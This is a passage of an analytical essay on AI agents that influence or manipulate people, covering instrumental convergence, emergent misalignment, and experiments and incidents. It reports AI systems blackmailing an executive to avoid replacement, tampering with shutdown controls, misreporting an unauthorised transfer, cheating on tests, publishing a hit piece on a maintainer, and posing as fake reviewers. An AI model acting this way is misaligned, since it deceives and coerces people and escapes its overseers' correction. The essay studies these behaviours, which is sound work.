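An AI system can develop an instrumental subgoal even when its final goal has no flaw. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, some things help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Standard examples are money, computing power and staying switched on.

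People's attitudes can be useful for the same reason. People control passwords, budgets and permission to publish, so an agent often needs someone's approval to finish its work. A person who notices something odd can stop the agent, so that person's silence is useful. Someone who trusts the agent checks its work less often, which saves time on later tasks. This holds whether the agent is booking a hotel or repairing software.

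Most of the ways to get approval are harmless, such as asking politely or doing good work. An agent has a reason to manipulate someone only if manipulation works better than honesty and this advantage outweighs whatever restraint it has learned. In a simple model, it chooses manipulation when

*V* × (*q<sub>m</sub>* − *q<sub>h</sub>*) > *c*

Here *V* is how much the agent values finishing the task, *q<sub>m</sub>* and *q<sub>h</sub>* are the chances of getting approval by manipulation and by honesty, and *c* is the strength of the restraint. Suppose *V* is 10 and *c* is 4. If manipulation works 80% of the time and honesty 60%, the advantage of manipulation is 2, which is less than *c*, so the agent stays honest. If the person has already refused an honest request, honesty may have no chance of working. In that case, if manipulation works half the time, its advantage is 5, which is more than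 *c*, so the agent manipulates.

The argument therefore applies only to an agent that can plan, so that it treats approval as a step towards something later. The agent must also be able to predict what will influence people, and have a goal that outweighs the restraints it has learned. The agent that invented identities to pressure the maintainer showed that today's language models have some ability to plan and to predict people. Experiments are needed to measure how often the goal outweighs the restraints.

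*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The shortcuts included taking another team's credits and tampering with the controls for shutting a machine down. Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

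Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of trials with a shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210, as the inequality predicts. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. The inequality also implies that models should break rules more readily when the task matters more, but telling them the stakes were critical made no difference. The models may have been looking for any route that worked, without weighing the task against the rules.

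These shortcuts mostly changed files and settings rather than people's beliefs, but some models then misled people about what they had done. One described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", which could keep a manager from questioning it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such statements don't prove deliberate deception.

Philosophers dispute how widely the general argument applies. *The Veto Variable* cites Gallow's conclusion that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards certain choices, such as those that keep more options open, but would not be guaranteed to make them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) adds that agents with different goals may choose different means. For example, a person's approval is useful to an agent only when that person has something the agent needs.

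An agent can also come to pursue a useful means as a goal in itself. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys brought no reward. An assistant trained on tasks where approval was scarce might go on seeking approval it no longer needed, but this is only an analogy.

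### When a narrow fault spreads

In 2025 researchers reported that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time after the same training.

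Models did not change in this way when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security lesson. The apparent intention behind an answer therefore seems to matter more than its content.

This is poor evidence that a model has acquired a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not goal-directed, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. A model that praises Nazi ideology in one answer and gives illegal advice in the next isn't leading anyone towards a particular outcome. The result matters for steering because a narrow fault might weaken a model's restraints in many situations. In the inequality above, *c* would fall for tasks the developer never thought to check.

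Reward hacking, which is specification gaming during training, can spread in a similar way. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) set out to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic result using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

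The researchers tested these models on other tasks. In one, the model assisted a trading firm whose board would expand its AI programme if one more human manager broke the rules. The model could turn the board against an innocent person by inventing a violation. Across this and other tests, the models that had learned to cheat were more misaligned than models whose training had no loopholes.

The effect is less reliable than that of insecure code. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at AISI to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the loopholes, but even the worst of these runs had overall misalignment rates of only about 4% to 6%. In a different set-up, one small model framed the manager in 65% of trials, but its overall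 misalignment rate was 12.8%. Such a high score in one scenario may reflect that scenario more than the model's general conduct.

### How well the remedies work

The most studied remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer instructs the model to behave badly or tells it that the bad behaviour is acceptable. The model can then learn the behaviour without also learning to ignore what people want. When Jose and Stastny told the model that cheating on the tests was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never cheated. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings with a single sentence that described the model as malicious. Golechha and colleagues could not confirm the benefit, because the rates they measured were low and the margins of error were wide.

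Jose and Stastny also trained a model, before it learned to cheat, on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on their misalignment measure (0.37 to 0.55) than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A model's statements about its values can therefore be a bad guide to how later training will change it.

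Another method of teaching in advance, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), did better. When a model was later trained on risky advice, the method cut its misalignment rate from 0.49 to 0.21 on similar questions and from 0.41 to 0.17 on others.

Some remedies for misalignment only hide it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling code. In another experiment, they trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with ordinary recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

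Inoculation prompting also left such triggers, though there were fewer when a model trained on its own answers. An instruction worded like the one used in training could set off the bad behaviour even if it meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers put the model into an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. A company could test an advice assistant thoroughly and still miss the few kinds of conversation in which it misleads people.

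A fault can also pass from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned. A developer might therefore pass on behaviour nobody chose by training on data that looks harmless.

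### Whether the models are only playing roles

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about scheming machines. If a test resembles one of these stories, a model may simply continue the story, and we would then learn little about how it behaves in ordinary use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review, points out that models cheated at chess especially when researchers had told them that they couldn't win by normal play. In another test, models often resisted being shut down, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that ambiguous instructions explained much of the resistance.

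This objection probably explains some of the more dramatic results, including some from the blackmail tests, but it doesn't explain everything. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their tasks to avoid the problem by using ordinary work files, giving the models no character to play and never mentioning the shortcut in the instructions. Models still took shortcuts in about one trial in twenty. Only 11 of the 1,680 trials showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, and the model took no shortcut in ten of those. The researchers could not rule out suspicions that the models didn't express, or role-play so deeply learned that it needs no prompting.

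Researchers also disagree about whether emergent misalignment is a change of persona. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature inside affected models. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect differed from a change of persona and that they could predict it from the training data. The closer a question was to that data in the model's internal representation, the worse the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. If they are right, bad training leaves habits tied to certain subjects and formats, and these resemble an agenda less than a villainous persona would.

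An agent that is only role-playing can still hurt people if it has real tools. The maintainer would have faced the same pressure if the agent had been acting out a story about hackers. Whether the agent is playing a role or pursuing a goal matters more for predicting its behavior, since a role may end when the cue disappears, but an agent with a goal would look for another way to reach it.

### Whether any goal lasts across tasks

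None of these experiments shows a model carrying one goal of its own from task to task. The CoinRun agent played only one game. In the tests of instrumental behaviour, three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the shortcuts, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. The closest result is that reinforcement learning led models to game objectives in settings unlike their training. That is a habit of taking high scores where they are available, which doesn't require a plan that outlasts the task.

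The tests were also poorly suited to finding such a plan, because the office tasks were short and the models had no long-running memory or contact with real people. So the claim that AI agents will have lasting agendas is still a forecast, and the experiments are only slight evidence against it. But an agent without a lasting agenda can still steer people, for example by manipulating someone whose approval it needs for a single task.

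### Whether companies drift in the same way

Companies, too, can end up pursuing a measure instead of the purpose behind it. In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank Wells Fargo $100 million because employees had secretly opened accounts for customers to meet sales targets. The bank wanted more business from its customers and measured this by counting accounts. Its employees acted much like the models that recorded invalid sales to reach a quota.

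This objection mostly holds for specification gaming. The cause is a bad measure in both cases, and the company chose the measure. Instrumental subgoals are also familiar, since salespeople have always had reasons to keep customers from hesitating. On these two routes, AI mainly adds a more capable system searching for the loophole or the shortcut.

The comparison is weaker for goal misgeneralisation. Anyone who read the bank's sales targets could have guessed what they would encourage, and the bank removed that pressure by dropping them. An assistant that has learned to get agreement may have been trained on a correct objective. In that case, rewriting the objective would not help, and the company would have to find the cases where the assistant fails and retrain it.

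## Cases in which AI agents tried to influence people without being told to

Without being told to, AI agents have pressed particular people to change a decision. This has happened in simulations, in a government test and on the open internet. Each time, the agent already had a task, and someone's decision interfered with it. To tell whether the agent also had a goal of its own, we have to look for behaviour that the task doesn't explain.

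### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a set of tests called *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best-known one, a model managed email for an invented company, with instructions to promote American industry. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive would soon replace the model with another one, and that the executive was having an affair. The model could send emails, so it could threaten to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

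Most leading models used blackmail in most trials. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

Anthropic also removed the possible reasons for blackmail to see which ones mattered. No model blackmailed anyone when the company's plans didn't conflict with the model's goal and nobody intended to replace the model, so knowing about the affair was not enough to cause blackmail. In another version, the executive still planned to replace the model, but with one that would pursue the same goal of helping American industry. Several models still used blackmail, even though it could not advance that goal.

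These two versions show different senses in which a system can have its own goals. If blackmail protects the assigned goal, it is an instrumental subgoal and fits only the weakest sense. If the successor has the same goal, the assignment no longer explains the blackmail, and the model seems to be protecting itself. Study co-author Benjamin Wright included both motives when he defined agentic misalignment for VentureBeat as an AI system acting against its company's interests either to preserve itself or to accomplish what it thinks it should do.

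The profit motive doesn't explain the blackmail well, because threatening an executive would harm the company using the model. That motive may help explain why developers released models that behaved this way. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that agents use. A critic could say Anthropic was selling agents before it had trained them to be safe as agents.

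### What later models did

Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. The company now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the text the models were first trained on, and that later training did too little to discourage it. The heise online article *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company's view that the original cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving.

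The results of different remedies give this explanation some support. Anthropic measured misbehaviour across three tests, one of them the blackmail scenario. Training a model on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the values behind the choice, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic then got the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much training text, using conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, even though these were much less like the tests.

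Training on advice about other people's dilemmas would probably have changed the models less if they had a stubborn desire to survive. The result fits better with the idea that they had learned a general picture of how an AI behaves, which better examples could replace. It doesn't prove this, since the training might also have taught them to recognise when someone was testing their ethics.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below 96%, so most of the improvement seems to be real, but some of the good behaviour depended on the model noticing the test. Anthropic adds that Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like this one and misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in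 unfamiliar situations.

### An agent that coached an employee

Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation in which an agent's influence was less crude than blackmail. The agent gradually helped a frightened employee do something the agent could not do itself. Another AI model played all the people and was instructed never to suggest taking information outside the company.

Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a safety team at a fictional version of Anthropic. The operator instructed it to be helpful and honest, and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found test results suggesting the company was about to exaggerate the safety of a new model. It raised the problem with the team and then with the company's leaders, who said they had seen the files and were confident in the published result. Atlas accepted this at first. Then the product launched, the employee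 responsible for the tests resigned, and the older results disappeared from the shared drive.

Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. In its private reasoning, it listed the people who might still help and noted that Jenny, a junior researcher, was scared but possibly willing to act. It gave her a link to the evidence, warned her that the link might soon stop working, and told her that researchers elsewhere were relying on the false result. When she said that she could lose her job, it replied that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career, and it offered her every document it had if she decided to go ahead. Jenny asked for wording that would make her look only curious about the method. Atlas drafted a question, and she posted it where researchers from other companies would see it.

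It is hard to say whether this was manipulation. Atlas told Jenny about the risks, its evidence was real within the story, and she made the first contact several times. She knew the outcome it was pursuing, but she could not see that Atlas had chosen her as its remaining route after its own email failed. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count this kind of coaching, because it consists of many messages that each seem reasonable.

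The company in the story would have gained from silence, so the profit motive explains the cover-up but not Atlas's response to it. Atlas's operator had asked it to do the right thing, and the company's leaders then told it to drop the matter, so whether it had an unassigned goal depends on which instruction counts. Many people outside the company would endorse what Atlas did, which makes this a different kind of problem from an agent that bullies someone to finish a task.

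Lynch and colleagues found the episode by adjusting their scenarios until some failures appeared. They then ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted only cases where the model itself sent confidential information outside the company. Opus 4.7 did this three times, six models did it once each, and the other six, including Opus 4.5, never did.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

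In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give a language model broad control of a computer. The agent's anonymous operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work.

Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, declined a code change from an AI agent. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, he was following a policy that requires a human contributor. The agent then researched his background and published an attack of about 1,100 words on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes this as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

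Shambaugh had already realised that the author was an AI agent, and he spent hours that day writing a public reply. The agent later apologised but left the attack online. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder, the operator apologised in case the "experiment" had harmed Shambaugh. The operator shut the agent down at Shambaugh's request.

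The operator also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that the software gives the model at the start of each session. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not let people or other AIs intimidate it. It also told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information. Nothing in the file told the agent to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

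The file ended with an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. Some lines contain spelling mistakes and sound as if a person wrote them, while others resemble AI writing. The agent had also used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up some of its attitude there.

This matters because the file was also the agent's memory. A model that starts each session without memory of the last can't easily carry an attitude from one task to the next, but it can if it reads the same file every time. If the agent wrote the line about not standing down, it acquired a lasting disposition that no person had chosen. That would be closer to a goal that persists across tasks than the behavior in the blackmail tests, although refusing to back down is a character trait rather than a goal. If the operator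 wrote the line, the attack was a foreseeable result of careless instructions.

### Who decided to attack him?

The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are personal estimates, but he explains his reasons for them.

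Shambaugh used the agent's public activity to show that it worked for 59 hours without a real break and published the attack eight hours into this period. A person would have struggled to keep that pace, and the long posts appeared too quickly for someone to have researched and written them by hand. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during those hours. Nobody outside has seen their private exchanges, and the operator had reason to play down any part in the attack. One reader who commented on Shambaugh's post suspected that a person had prompted the attack, because it differed so much from the agent's other writing.

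Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator ordered the attack, because either explanation is worrying. If the operator did order it, the attack would show that personal harassment is now easy and hard to trace. That is a fair point about the danger to the next victim, but the two explanations point to different problems. In the first, a person used a better tool to harass someone. If the operator didn't order the attack, the agent added the hostility itself, and watching for people with bad intentions would not have prevented it.

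Money probably wasn't the motive for the attack. The operator described the project as a social experiment and mentioned no income from it. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and anyone who bought early could have profited from the attention. Shambaugh thinks strangers were more likely than the operator to have created the coin. The operator may also have wanted attention, which is a human motive but not a corporate one.

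The attack could have served the task, since a maintainer who gave in would have accepted the code. But it was a poor method, because publicly insulting a volunteer is more likely to harden a refusal than reverse it, and the agent could have worked on many projects besides matplotlib. The agent may have been acting out the combative character in its file more than pursuing approval. Running the same models with and without the combative lines would help to separate these explanations, but the operator switched between several models from several providers, so it may be difficult to determine which one wrote the post.

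### Pressure on a maintainer during a government test

The July 2026 exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced much better records. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure models' hacking skills. Across 122 runs, it asked seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, searched the internet for terms related to the challenge and found a public software project. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent apparently mistook the project for part of the task. It tried to add malicious code, which needed a maintainer's approval.

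The agent researched the maintainers and wrote to them under invented names. It also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. After someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. According to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to wait a few minutes before commenting as the reviewer "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then thanked the second account for the support.

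This is manipulation under almost any definition, because the plan depended on the maintainer not knowing who was speaking, and the agent reasoned about how the timing would look to other people. If the project had nothing to do with the challenge, the agent pressured the maintainer because of a mistake, and doing so could not have helped with the task.

It ended because people were suspicious. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Its security staff noticed the activity through general network traffic monitoring, because the exercise had no live monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

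### How much the AISI figures show

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The run counts therefore break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0% |

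Later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left, so one run could make the next more likely to go wrong. The results therefore don't show that Mythos 5 had a one-in-five chance of doing this each time. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. Some were aimed at other AI systems, so fewer than 19 were attempts to influence people.

Open internet access and disabled safety filters made such behaviour easier. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in these circumstances.

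Open access let the agent reach the maintainer. The faulty instructions better explain why it chose to deceive him, since they seemed to leave no honest way to solve the challenge. But AISI reports that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

The agent's only evident aim was to finish a test that had no commercial purpose, so it had goals of its own in only the weakest sense.

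### Whether the agent knew that people were real

AISI's technical report, as Willison quotes it, leaves open how far Mythos 5 understood that it was acting against real people. Agents in these exercises normally work on invented targets. If Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was fictional, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real. The replay by Järviniemi and colleagues makes that explanation less convincing, because most of the models often went ahead despite saying that the attack would harm real people.

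Anthropic (2026) found something similar when it investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These attacks mainly targeted computers, not people's beliefs. In July Anthropic had said its models seemed to think the real internet was part of the simulation, but it later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

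In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might cause harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

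Anthropic calls this biased reasoning: the model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. An agent's restraint towards people could therefore fail even if it isn't hostile to them. For example, an agent that has learned not to deceive real people may still deceive someone if it persuades itself that the person is part of an exercise.

In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

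### Thickstun and Schneier on rogue AI

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that people should not treat every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". In his view, the agents pursued their objectives in ways their operators didn't intend. He sees no sign of the science-fiction scenario in which AI rapidly becomes more intelligent until people can't control it. He also distrusts AI companies' accounts of their own incidents, because stories about powerful systems attract investment and could lead to regulation that suits the largest companies.

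Bruce Schneier is more worried. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, some people suspected a publicity stunt. Schneier told Anadolu that this explanation became harder to believe once similar behaviour appeared elsewhere, including in AISI's exercise. He thinks the agents can misunderstand the situation and do the wrong thing, but he doesn't think they are malicious.

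The two men agree about most of what happened, and neither claims that the agents had an agenda. Thickstun's suspicion of publicity applies best to tests that AI companies run and report themselves, and much less to the attack on Shambaugh, who had no AI product to sell. AISI isn't selling anything either, but an institute whose job is to find dangerous behaviour benefits when people take that behaviour seriously.

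Schneier points out that the behaviour keeps appearing, but that may be partly because people have been looking much harder for it. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs that they had reached the internet, and found its four incidents and nothing else as severe. Such conduct therefore looks very rare, but in most of the records the model had no opportunity or reason to attack anyone.

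Anthropic's assessment supports Thickstun on whether the agents had goals of their own. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt by the agents to hide what they had done. But the AISI agent did try to hide its activity, and agents in that exercise worked together, so Anthropic's findings can't be assumed to apply there. The company says it will assess those records separately.

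An outside investigation may settle some of this. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents, with access to staff and records. AISI has also said it intends to review its own case with METR. METR published a report about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), that report covered the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

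### A few people instead of an audience

Each person these agents targeted controlled a decision that the agent needed. The executive could stop the replacement, the maintainers could approve the code, and Jenny could post where Atlas couldn't. A feed, by contrast, influences people because every additional user who watches for longer brings in more money.

This difference affects how many people each system has a reason to influence. Suppose an agent needs one person to approve its code, while a company wants as many people as possible to buy something. Suppose also that each person approached has, hypothetically, an independent 30% chance of complying. If each approaches *n* people, the agent's chance of getting at least one approval is 1 − 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>, and the company can expect 0.3*n* purchases.

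| People approached | Agent's chance of getting approval | Company's expected purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 97% | 3 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 6 |

An agent with a limited task has little reason to steer a large population, even if it is willing to steer a person in its way. Influencing 20 people instead of 10 barely helps the agent, but it doubles a company's sales. The agent may still put far more effort into the person in its way than a feed would, by researching their background and inventing people to agree with it.

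The attack on Shambaugh doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, because the agent tried to pressure him by changing what other people thought of him. Anyone who believed the post was also misled. Still, the agent was trying to influence readers as a way to reach one maintainer.

An AI agent with a goal nobody assigned it could have a reason to influence many people if it needed their consent to reach that goal. For example, an assistant whose goal was to stay in use would benefit from each user who came to depend on it. None of the agents in these cases tried anything of that kind. The evidence that software steers whole populations still comes from feeds and advertising, where companies set the goal.

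## Whether speed, scale and persuasive skill depend on whose goal is served

Unlike a feed, an AI agent can hold a conversation, answer objections and tailor its arguments to each person. It doesn't get tired, and thousands of copies can run at once. Some people conclude that an agent with a goal nobody gave it would be far more dangerous than a company with an engagement target, because it could influence more people, and each of them more strongly.

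However, a company can pay to use the same abilities. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that the computing for one persuasive conversation costs about $0.05, and that an AI campaign would spend about $48 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for conventional persuasion. The estimate assumes that one conversation in twenty gains a vote, so computing accounts for only about $1 of the $48. Most of the rest presumably goes towards getting people to talk to the chatbot. That favours companies, which already have customers and advertising budgets.

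Several suppliers sell models with about the same persuasive skill. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 40.7% of shoppers chose sponsored products when a chatbot promoted them and hid its intent, with no significant differences between five leading models.

An AI system can therefore apply speed, scale and persuasive skill to any goal, whoever set it. These abilities make a goal nobody assigned worse than a company's goal only if the goal's source changes how well the system persuades, how long its influence lasts before someone stops it, or whether many systems push people the same way.

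### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

Conversation makes AI more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking to a model changed people's political attitudes 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

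The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies by vote and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best could win £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically already held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Random online workers** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
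| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Top performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, in which they saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

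The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write short messages at the debaters' pace. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

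Speed therefore makes each conversation more persuasive and allows more of them. Tirelessness seems to matter less. The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in their effectiveness. An AI that never rests can work longer, but its stamina probably doesn't make it more persuasive in a given hour.

The effect depended little on whether the claims were accurate. How strongly participants suspected a persuader of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their judgement would therefore do little to protect them from a model that argued from false claims, whether for a company or for a goal of its own.

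The fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was persuading people to give to charity, so its skill doesn't depend on the profit motive either.

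### Manipulating often and manipulating well

Most of this was ordinary persuasion with facts or supposed facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), studies manipulation more directly. It distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it (its efficacy).

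They tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Two groups talked with the model about public policy, investments or health supplements. In both, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to put more money into a risky fund. They instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, in one group, and not to deceive anyone or invent information in the other. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

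The researchers measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where another language model checked the replies for eight manipulative tactics. That model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they gave only the hidden goal. But the more manipulative version was often no more successful. The following percentages, calculated from the study's counts, show the share of people who changed sides among those who at first leaned against the option that the model or cards promoted.

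| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| **Investments** | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| **Health supplements** | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only for health supplements. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. These appeals may have backfired, or the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

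The 8.8% figure applies to AIs with their own goals only in the weakest sense, because the instructions supplied the goal. The table suggests that manipulative methods often add little to the effect of the model arguing for one side, so counting manipulative replies is a poor way to measure how much people were influenced.

The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model on Americans and then releases it worldwide could badly misjudge the model's influence.

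A smaller experiment also found that a hidden goal was enough to steer people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. Participants imagined facing a decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with the agent.

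One agent tried to help. Another had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

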